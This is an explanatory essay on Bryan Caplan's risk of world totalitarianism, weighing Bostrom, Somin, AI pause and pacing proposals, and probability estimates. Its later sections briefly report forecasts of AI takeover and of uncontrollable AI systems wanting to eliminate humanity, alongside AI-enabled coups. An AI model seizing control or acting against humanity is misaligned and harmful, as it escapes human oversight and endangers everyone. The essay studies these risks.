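While Caplan was writing the chapter, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than today's separate states do. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger lies in what happens afterwards.

Caplan's reply leaves out the risk that a totalitarian power could take over a divided world, and Bostrom's suggestion depends on how likely that is. Caplan considers it very unlikely, so for him a world government mostly adds risk. But if AI allowed one country or company to dominate all the others, a divided world would be dangerous too, and a democratic world government might be safer.

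The law professor Ilya Somin sides with Caplan in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*. Somin favours free trade and a strong presumption of open borders, and he objects to a world state largely because nobody could emigrate from it. He also expects voters, who already know little about their own governments, to understand even less about a world government. A federal constitution might restrain it, but he notes that central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have tended to gain power over time.

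Somin illustrates how a small annual risk accumulates by supposing that a democratic world government has a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. He puts the chance over a century at 37%, but it is actually about 63%, since 37% is roughly the chance that the government would remain a democracy. The correction strengthens his argument, though the 1% is only an illustration. He thinks the real risk could be higher because most of the world's people have little or no experience of stable democracy. Even so, he guesses that the chance of a world government becoming totalitarian within a century or two is far below 50%.

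Somin's alternative is cooperation between a few major powers. The United States, the European Union, India, Japan and China produce most greenhouse gases, and each has a reason to keep to an agreement because it is so large that the agreement would probably collapse if it cheated. Somin also points to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which curbed the pollution that was damaging the ozone layer, and to the World Trade Organization, which has lowered trade barriers without becoming a government. This reasoning holds when a few countries cause most of the harm, but it is much less reassuring if one laboratory in any country could cause a catastrophe.

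### When separate states are the greater danger

James Hughes, who wrote another chapter of the 2008 book, thought that people who study catastrophic risks had a libertarian bias. In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, Hughes (2008) agreed that governments are risky but wrote that "there are also risks of anarchy".

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gave this concern a precise form. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define that condition:

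- States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from committing illegal acts, even acts that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between countries when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

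He asks readers to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A few people would then destroy cities, and governments could stop them only by watching everyone. In other cases the danger comes from states, for example if a new weapon gives a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first. A global authority could forbid the weapon's use, but better policing at home would not solve the problem. A virus that one person could make and that could kill billions would require both universal surveillance and a global authority, since a single country that refused to police its laboratories would endanger all the rest. Somin's agreement between major powers would not cover this case unless those powers could compel all other countries to comply.

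Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also gives no overall verdict on world government. He grants that a world government captured by a pernicious ideology might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live, which is very close to Caplan's point about outside comparison. The authority he has in mind would need to settle only disputes that could devastate civilisation, and one dominant superpower could in theory do this without a formal world state.

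Bostrom makes two further points that Caplan's chapter does not address. First, a dangerous discovery could spread within days, while a surveillance system takes years to build, so governments that wait until the danger is obvious may act too late. Second, a system built carefully in calm times could reduce the risk of totalitarianism if it prevented governments from building a worse one in a panic. The second point is more speculative. Later rulers could misuse a system that its builders had left on standby, and Bostrom himself calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism".

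Caplan and Bostrom could both be right, since Caplan warns against exaggerated fears and Bostrom asks what to do if a fear is justified. But people have to judge whether a fear is justified before any disaster happens, and a government that wants more power will prefer to conclude that it is.

### Caplan's doubts about international institutions

In a 2018 interview published by Wiblin and Harris, Wiblin raised the more practical objection that international institutions have greatly reduced the risk of war, possibly including war between the United States and Russia. He also credited norms against international conflict and efforts to control nuclear weapons. Caplan was doubtful. He could not think of a time when the United Nations had done much to reduce tension during the Cold War, and he thought the important nuclear agreements were basically bilateral. He conceded that the WTO was a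 better example, though for trade rather than peace.

Caplan acknowledged that he has less reason to fear these institutions if, as he argues, they achieve little. He said he would become nervous only if the United Nations were seriously in charge of deciding what human rights people have. Wiblin still favoured coordination but agreed that its supporters should take the danger seriously.

By 2022 Caplan had become much more sceptical that countries could unite peacefully. On the Utilitarian Podcast, he said it would be amazing to reach world government without a third world war. He argued that the United Nations agrees on very little because it includes almost every country, while a selective alliance such as NATO can do more but makes enemies of those outside it. He also noted that there were more countries than fifty years earlier. He still thought that a world government would raise the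 risk of a crushing tyranny from very slight to at least medium.

This differs sharply from the gradual, peaceful path in the 2008 chapter. Caplan may have been thinking of several centuries there and of the near future in 2022, but the change still affects his argument. If only a world war can unite the world, a treaty on a shared danger is much less likely to do so. In his answer to Bostrom, Caplan also assumed that a world government would begin democratically, but one that won such a war might not.

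### Pausing AI

People now apply arguments like Caplan's most directly to the shared danger of AI. In 2023 a group of people who worry about AI debated whether governments should pause its development. Scott Alexander reports in *Pause For Thought* that they disagreed even about what a pause meant, but roughly agreed that a successful one would ban the most advanced models, such as those trained with more computing power than GPT-4, and still allow smaller ones.

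Barnett (2023) considers a pause that holds back advanced AI for more than ten years and has no fixed end in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. He argues that maintaining it for long would probably require a world government, and that maintaining it for more than a few decades might require a global police state. A country that broke the pause could become immensely rich, and governments have failed to eliminate tax havens even though a country gains much less from being one.

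Enforcement would also become harder over time. Barnett estimates that the computing needed to train human-level AI might eventually cost only about $1 million at 2023 prices. The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, so even if a ban made hardware about ten times as expensive, a decade of progress could cancel the increase. Better algorithms also reduce the cost. Researchers find many of them in small experiments and publish them, so governments would have to restrict what people normally regard as free speech.

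Nora Belrose, in *AI pause will likely backfire*, agrees that the institutions needed to enforce a pause would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny too much. Barnett, however, would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, though he did not think the evidence in 2023 justified one.

One objection is that governments would probably abandon a pause before they built a police state to preserve it. A short pause would also need much less enforcement. Barnett is undecided about short pauses, but he warns that governments may extend them, as Germany did when a three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011 became part of a complete phase-out. But Germany closed its reactors without becoming a police state, and bans on human cloning have lasted without a world government. The best reason to think an AI ban would be harder to keep is that no country expected cloning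 to make it many times richer.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, questions whether countries would always want to break an agreement. He imagines two countries racing to build superintelligent AI. The chance of human extinction is 50% if the first country builds it alone, 60% if its rival builds it first, and 10% if both hold back. A country that expects its rival to race has a reason to race too. But if the rival holds back, racing raises the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points, which may outweigh anything the winner could gain.

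So each country might keep the agreement out of self-interest, as long as it could check that the other was doing the same. But both must believe in the danger, and Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that doesn't may race whatever its rival does. He also worries that international restraint tends to concentrate power, and he is unsure a world government would be desirable even if it made AI much safer. He points to more limited tools, such as treaties, export controls and inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. These have a good chance of working while advanced AI depends on huge numbers of chips from a few suppliers. If training becomes as cheap as Barnett expects, inspectors would have to look far beyond large data centres.

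### Pacing AI

The main proposals of 2026 are much more limited than an indefinite pause. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who opposes a general pause, outlined US legislation in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

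David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December, meaning that companies shape regulation to suit themselves, often at the expense of competitors. Caplan's worry is different, but regulatory capture could contribute to it. Rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow would leave fewer companies at the frontier, making it easier for a small group to have exclusive access to the best AI.

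Neither proposal would create a world government. A verified agreement between sovereign states would resemble the first steps of Caplan's path, because it would begin with a shared danger and probably lead to pressure on countries that refused to join. But the members would keep their own governments, laws and armies, and people could compare life in one country with life in another. Caplan's mechanism needs an agency that takes over domestic policy. An inspectorate that counts chips and checks large training runs would be far from that, but an agency that decided which AI systems each country could use would be much closer, because AI may come to do much of the world's work. Governments could reduce the danger by giving inspectors a narrow task, denying them armed forces of their own and keeping the right to withdraw, though that right would also weaken the agreement.

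A joint project to build AI might concentrate power more than an agreement to slow down. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought discussed a version of this concern in "Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?" (2024). Merging the Western projects would end the race between them, but might intensify the race with China. It would also remove the checks that rival projects place on each other, so they saw concentration of power as a major argument against merging. Their reasoning about companies and laboratories resembles Caplan's case for keeping many countries.

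### Caplan's remedies

Caplan does not want to stop the technologies that could help a totalitarian regime. He thinks it is extremely hard to prevent the development of anything people want to buy, and that the benefits of these technologies are too large to give up. He writes that it would be "madness" to make everyone die of old age to avoid a small risk of murder by the secret police in a thousand years.

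Caplan would instead leave individuals free to use new technology and scrutinise governments that do so. He accepts, for example, that both private and government use of genetic engineering are slippery slopes, but thinks they lead to different outcomes. He expects parents' choices to produce a healthier and cleverer population that is still diverse, because parents want different things for their children. A government might start by screening out violent temperaments and eventually screen out dissent as well. This argument depends on the harm coming from uniformity. It gives less guidance about technologies that would let one free individual kill millions, which are the ones that lead Bostrom to consider stronger policing.

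Caplan wants governments to keep competing with each other. They then have to treat people well to keep workers and capital, and everyone can see which policies work. Countries can still have the benefits of an integrated economy, because any of them can lower its trade barriers without a treaty or political union. Caplan rejects xenophobia as a defence against world government and would rather influence the emerging global culture than break it up. However, free trade does little about pandemics or dangerous AI, so countries would still need agreements like those Somin describes.

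Caplan also recommends teaching people about totalitarianism. The public knows much more about Hitler's crimes than about those of Lenin, Stalin and Mao. Historians of the Holocaust have helped people see the connection between racial hatred and genocide, and he hopes that others could do the same for the connection between political centralisation and totalitarianism. The second connection is harder to teach because twentieth-century totalitarian regimes arose within single countries, not from voluntary unions between them.

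In 2018 Caplan told Wiblin that people who know history usually use it for their own purposes, and that research on education had made him pessimistic about whether they apply its lessons fairly. He suggested voting for boring politicians with no new ideas.

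## How likely and how bad

Caplan estimates a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 years. This excludes world tyrannies that collapse sooner and totalitarian states that rule only part of the world, however long they last. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, he also gives the probability he would assign if he knew one more fact about the future.

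| What Caplan knows | His probability |
|---|---|
| Only what he knew in 2008 | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and reproductive freedom prevails | 3% |
| The same screening exists under extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries does not fall in the next 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

On these numbers, political unification matters much more than genetic technology. The two screening figures differ by a factor of about three, while the two figures for the number of countries differ by a factor of 250.

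### Do the figures fit together?

A person's overall probability should equal the average of their conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely they think each condition is. The screening figures easily fit this rule. If cheap screening is certain to arrive and one of the two policies follows, a 71% chance of reproductive freedom, which Caplan could well believe, gives an overall probability of 5%.

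The figures for countries are harder to square with the rest of the chapter. Suppose that the world either keeps all its countries or ends up with one, and call the chance of a single country *w*. Then

0.25*w* + 0.001(1 − *w*) = 0.05,

which makes *w* about 20%. The world could also end up with fewer countries than today but more than one, and Caplan gives no figure for that case. If it had a 50% chance of happening and carried a 5% risk, the chance of a single country would have to drop to about 10%.

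Yet Caplan also writes that over a few centuries world government "seems likely to gradually emerge". If "likely" means a probability above one half, and world government means a single country, then his 25% estimate for a single-country world puts the risk from world government alone above 12.5%. To keep the total at 5%, he would have to lower that estimate to less than 10%.

The contradiction might disappear if the world government were a federation whose members stayed formally separate countries, as the members of the European Union have. World government could then be likely even if a single country was unlikely. Caplan may have had something like this in mind, because his figure for a world that keeps all its countries is 0.1% and not zero. But if the federation's members all still count as countries, the 0.1% applies to it, which makes it 250 times safer than a single state. That can't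 be right if its central government has the same powers as a single state's. Caplan's argument depends on whether anybody lives outside the regime's reach, which the number of formal countries doesn't measure. He probably never checked his percentages against his sentence about world government.

The 25% is also high because it requires a world state to turn totalitarian and then stay that way for a thousand years. Even if every world state turned totalitarian, a 25% chance of lasting that long would require an annual risk of losing power of about 0.14%. Caplan's guess about a Stalin who never aged and had nuclear weapons implied an annual risk of about 0.3%. The absence of foreign rivals is a reason to expect a world regime to last longer, but it would have to face only about half that risk.

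### The next hundred years

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile written for people choosing a career, multiplies three guesses about roughly the next century:

- a 25% chance that future technologies, particularly AI, make it technically possible for a ruler to entrench himself
- a 25% chance that a leader or group tries to do it
- a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed.

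The product of the three estimates is about 0.3%. The profile describes all three as "pretty uncertain". Doubling each one raises the result to 2.5%, and halving each lowers it to 0.04%.

A constant risk of 0.3% a century would add up to about 3% over ten centuries, so much of the gap between this estimate and Caplan's comes from the time span. But the risk might not stay constant. Once the technology exists, it will probably continue to exist, and then only the second and third guesses matter. Together they give a risk of 1.25% a century, or about 12% over ten. If AI instead settles who holds power within the next hundred years, later centuries might add very little risk.

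The two estimates also concern different events. 80,000 Hours counts a single large country whose rulers entrench themselves indefinitely, while Caplan counts only a world government. But 80,000 Hours mostly has in mind regimes that last for many millennia or forever, while Caplan requires only a thousand years. An earlier version of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* reported Caplan's figure as a 5% risk of "perpetual totalitarianism" and called the true risk much lower because most long-lasting regimes would not be truly perpetual, though Caplan had not said they would be. The current version quotes his estimate in full.

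For the next hundred years, Caplan may be the less worried of the two. His 5% would be about 0.5% a century if spread evenly. But in an August 2008 post for Econlib, he wrote that nuclear war was the only danger in the book that gave him pause. It wasn't clear to him that any of the others threatened living people more than air travel does, and he had never lost a night's sleep over his own scenario. He must therefore put nearly all of the 5% in later centuries, which fits his view that world government is a long way off.

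### Estimates that take AI into account

Caplan chose his numbers before anyone had described in detail how AI could replace a ruler's human supporters. More recent estimates account for this possibility, but they are for different events.

In *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Tom Davidson guessed that the United States has about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years. Without AI, he would put the chance of a coup at around 2%, based on existing political trends. For Caplan's scenario to follow, the coup's leader would also have to dominate the rest of the world, impose totalitarian rule on it and make the regime last a thousand years. Nobody has a good way to estimate how often a coup would lead that far. If, for illustration, one in twenty did, Davidson's guess would imply a 0.5% risk within 30 years, the same as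 Caplan's average risk per century.

Scott Alexander's figures in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* are higher but cover more. He gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems humans could no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he sees a 30% chance that human potential is permanently curtailed in some other way, or 24% overall. This includes AI that serves a regime with abhorrent values, but also partly misaligned AI, nuclear war and an engineered plague. He doesn't divide the 24% among them, so it is only an upper limit for lasting tyranny.

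### Are such guesses worth making?

Nobody can check Caplan's 5% estimate against past cases, the way a forecaster can check a one-in-six chance of rain against hundreds of similar days. Its only test could take up to two thousand years.

Other guesses about catastrophe vary so much that it is hard to trust any one of them. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that AI experts' answers on the chance of human extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Aird (2020), who compiled a database of published estimates, warns that many of the estimators had seen each other's numbers, so agreement between them is weak evidence. He adds that it is often unclear what someone was estimating, which was the problem with the "perpetual" version of Caplan's figure. Paul Christiano, a researcher in the database, said he would give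 different numbers if asked again. In 2015, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong put figures on the risks from asteroids, pandemics and AI, but thought nobody could quantify the chance of bad global governance causing a collapse without recovery.

Caplan defends giving probabilities by saying that economists like to ask each other "What's your p?" because a number makes a disagreement clear. Putting two risks at 2% and 0.1% shows which one worries someone more, while calling both "serious" does not. Anyone who gives a number is also committed to changing it when relevant evidence arrives. Caplan accepts that his figures are much harder to refine than the odds of an asteroid impact, but thinks this is a poor reason to take totalitarianism less seriously. People compare things they can measure well with things they can't all the time. For example, a scientist would probably rather lose one IQ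 point than his "creative spark", even though only IQ has an accurate test.

This defence is partly convincing. We can see the conflict between a 5% risk and a "likely" world government only because Caplan wrote down percentages. But a figure can be useful for finding contradictions and still be too unreliable to base policy on. Caplan's later bets are more useful in this respect, because someone can lose them. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes the two men's disagreement about AI and then sets exact terms, under which Karnofsky wins $5,000 if at least one of several listed outcomes has plausibly occurred by the end of 2044.

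### What unification would have to achieve

Caplan's figures can be used to estimate how much a world government must reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. If merging all countries into one raises the risk of lasting totalitarianism from 0.1% to 25%, and such a regime is as bad as extinction, the merger must lower the risk of extinction by about 25 percentage points. The required reduction is about 12 points if the regime is half as bad as extinction, and about 50 if it is twice as bad. Compared with Caplan's overall estimate of 5%, which already allows for some chance of unification, the added risk of totalitarianism is 20 points.

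Whether a world government could achieve this depends on how dangerous the future would be without one. Aird's database includes Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six existential risk over a century, which covers permanent dystopia as well as extinction. If that risk stayed constant for a thousand years, it would add up to about 84%, and a world government that removed a third of it would be worth the 25% risk of totalitarianism. Someone who finds most of these dangers no more frightening than air travel would think that trade absurd.

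The calculation also assumes that unification causes the extra risk, which a conditional probability doesn't show. A totalitarian state could conquer every other country, in which case tyranny caused the unification. Or public demand for strong central control might cause both unification and tyranny. For example, suppose that half of all single-country worlds arise through conquest and carry a 45% risk, and half arise by treaty and carry a 5% risk. The average risk is 25%, but unifying by treaty would add only about 5 points.

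In 2008, Caplan expected any union of countries to be democratic, so he could have dismissed conquest. By 2022, he doubted that countries could unite peacefully, which made conquest harder to dismiss.

His screening figures raise the same problem. Caplan puts the risk at 3% if people can use genetic screening freely, compared with 5% overall. Screening might lower the risk directly, and he suggests that it could prevent the birth of a future Stalin. But governments that allow reproductive freedom probably respect other freedoms too, which alone would make totalitarianism less likely. Providing genetic tests in a dictatorship would not have the same effect.

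### Worse than extinction?

These comparisons depend on how bad lasting totalitarianism would be. Caplan warns against treating it as minor just because most people would survive. Even in Cambodia, which had the highest death rate of any totalitarian regime, 75% of the population was still alive after three years of Khmer Rouge rule. But he suggests that "perhaps an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction", and quotes a passage from *1984* in which the regime promises a world of ever more pain.

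Ten years later Caplan sounded milder. He told Wiblin and Harris that a regime lasting 1,000 or 10,000 years was "not bad" compared with permanent extinction, though still a pretty bad outcome. The two remarks may be consistent, because the second is about a regime that ends, after which people could recover, as they could not from extinction. In a passage quoted in the earlier 80,000 Hours profile, Ord similarly calls a dystopia an existential catastrophe if it destroys almost all of humanity's potential, and a dark age if it ends with that potential intact. Caplan's 5% covers both kinds, so it would be a mistake to multiply all of it by the badness of an eternal tyranny.

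A totalitarian regime might last longest if it used drugs or genetic engineering to make people as docile as in *Brave New World*, because a docile population would be the least likely to escape. Such a regime might also be less cruel than others, such as Stalin's. Whether it would still be a disaster depends on what makes a life good. If only happiness matters, its people might be better off than many people are today. But Caplan told Wiblin and Harris that even if a regime bred people to like it, their world would be a "terrible hellish dystopia", because it would have crushed the meaning out of human life.

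Alexander is more optimistic about dictators who take power with AI. He thinks things would "probably go fine" in most cases, because a ruler who is completely secure in a world of abundance has no reason to be brutal except sadism, and most people aren't that sadistic. But people who seize absolute power are not a random sample. Davidson argues that rule by one person selects more strongly for psychopaths than rule by ten, and that a group also brings more moral views and more room for compromise. A secure ruler with ordinary motives could also do great harm by imposing a mistaken ideal that nobody can correct. 80,000 Hours adds that the victims might include AI systems, if they matter morally and a regime uses them in ways that make them suffer.

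In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson ranked AI-enabled coups as the second most important danger of AI, behind a takeover by AI itself and ahead of AI-assisted bioterrorism. He reasoned that a biological weapon would have trouble killing everyone and that few people want to do that, whereas many want power. He also found it easy to imagine a ruler who seized power with AI keeping it for a very long time. He said he had not thought about the comparison in depth.
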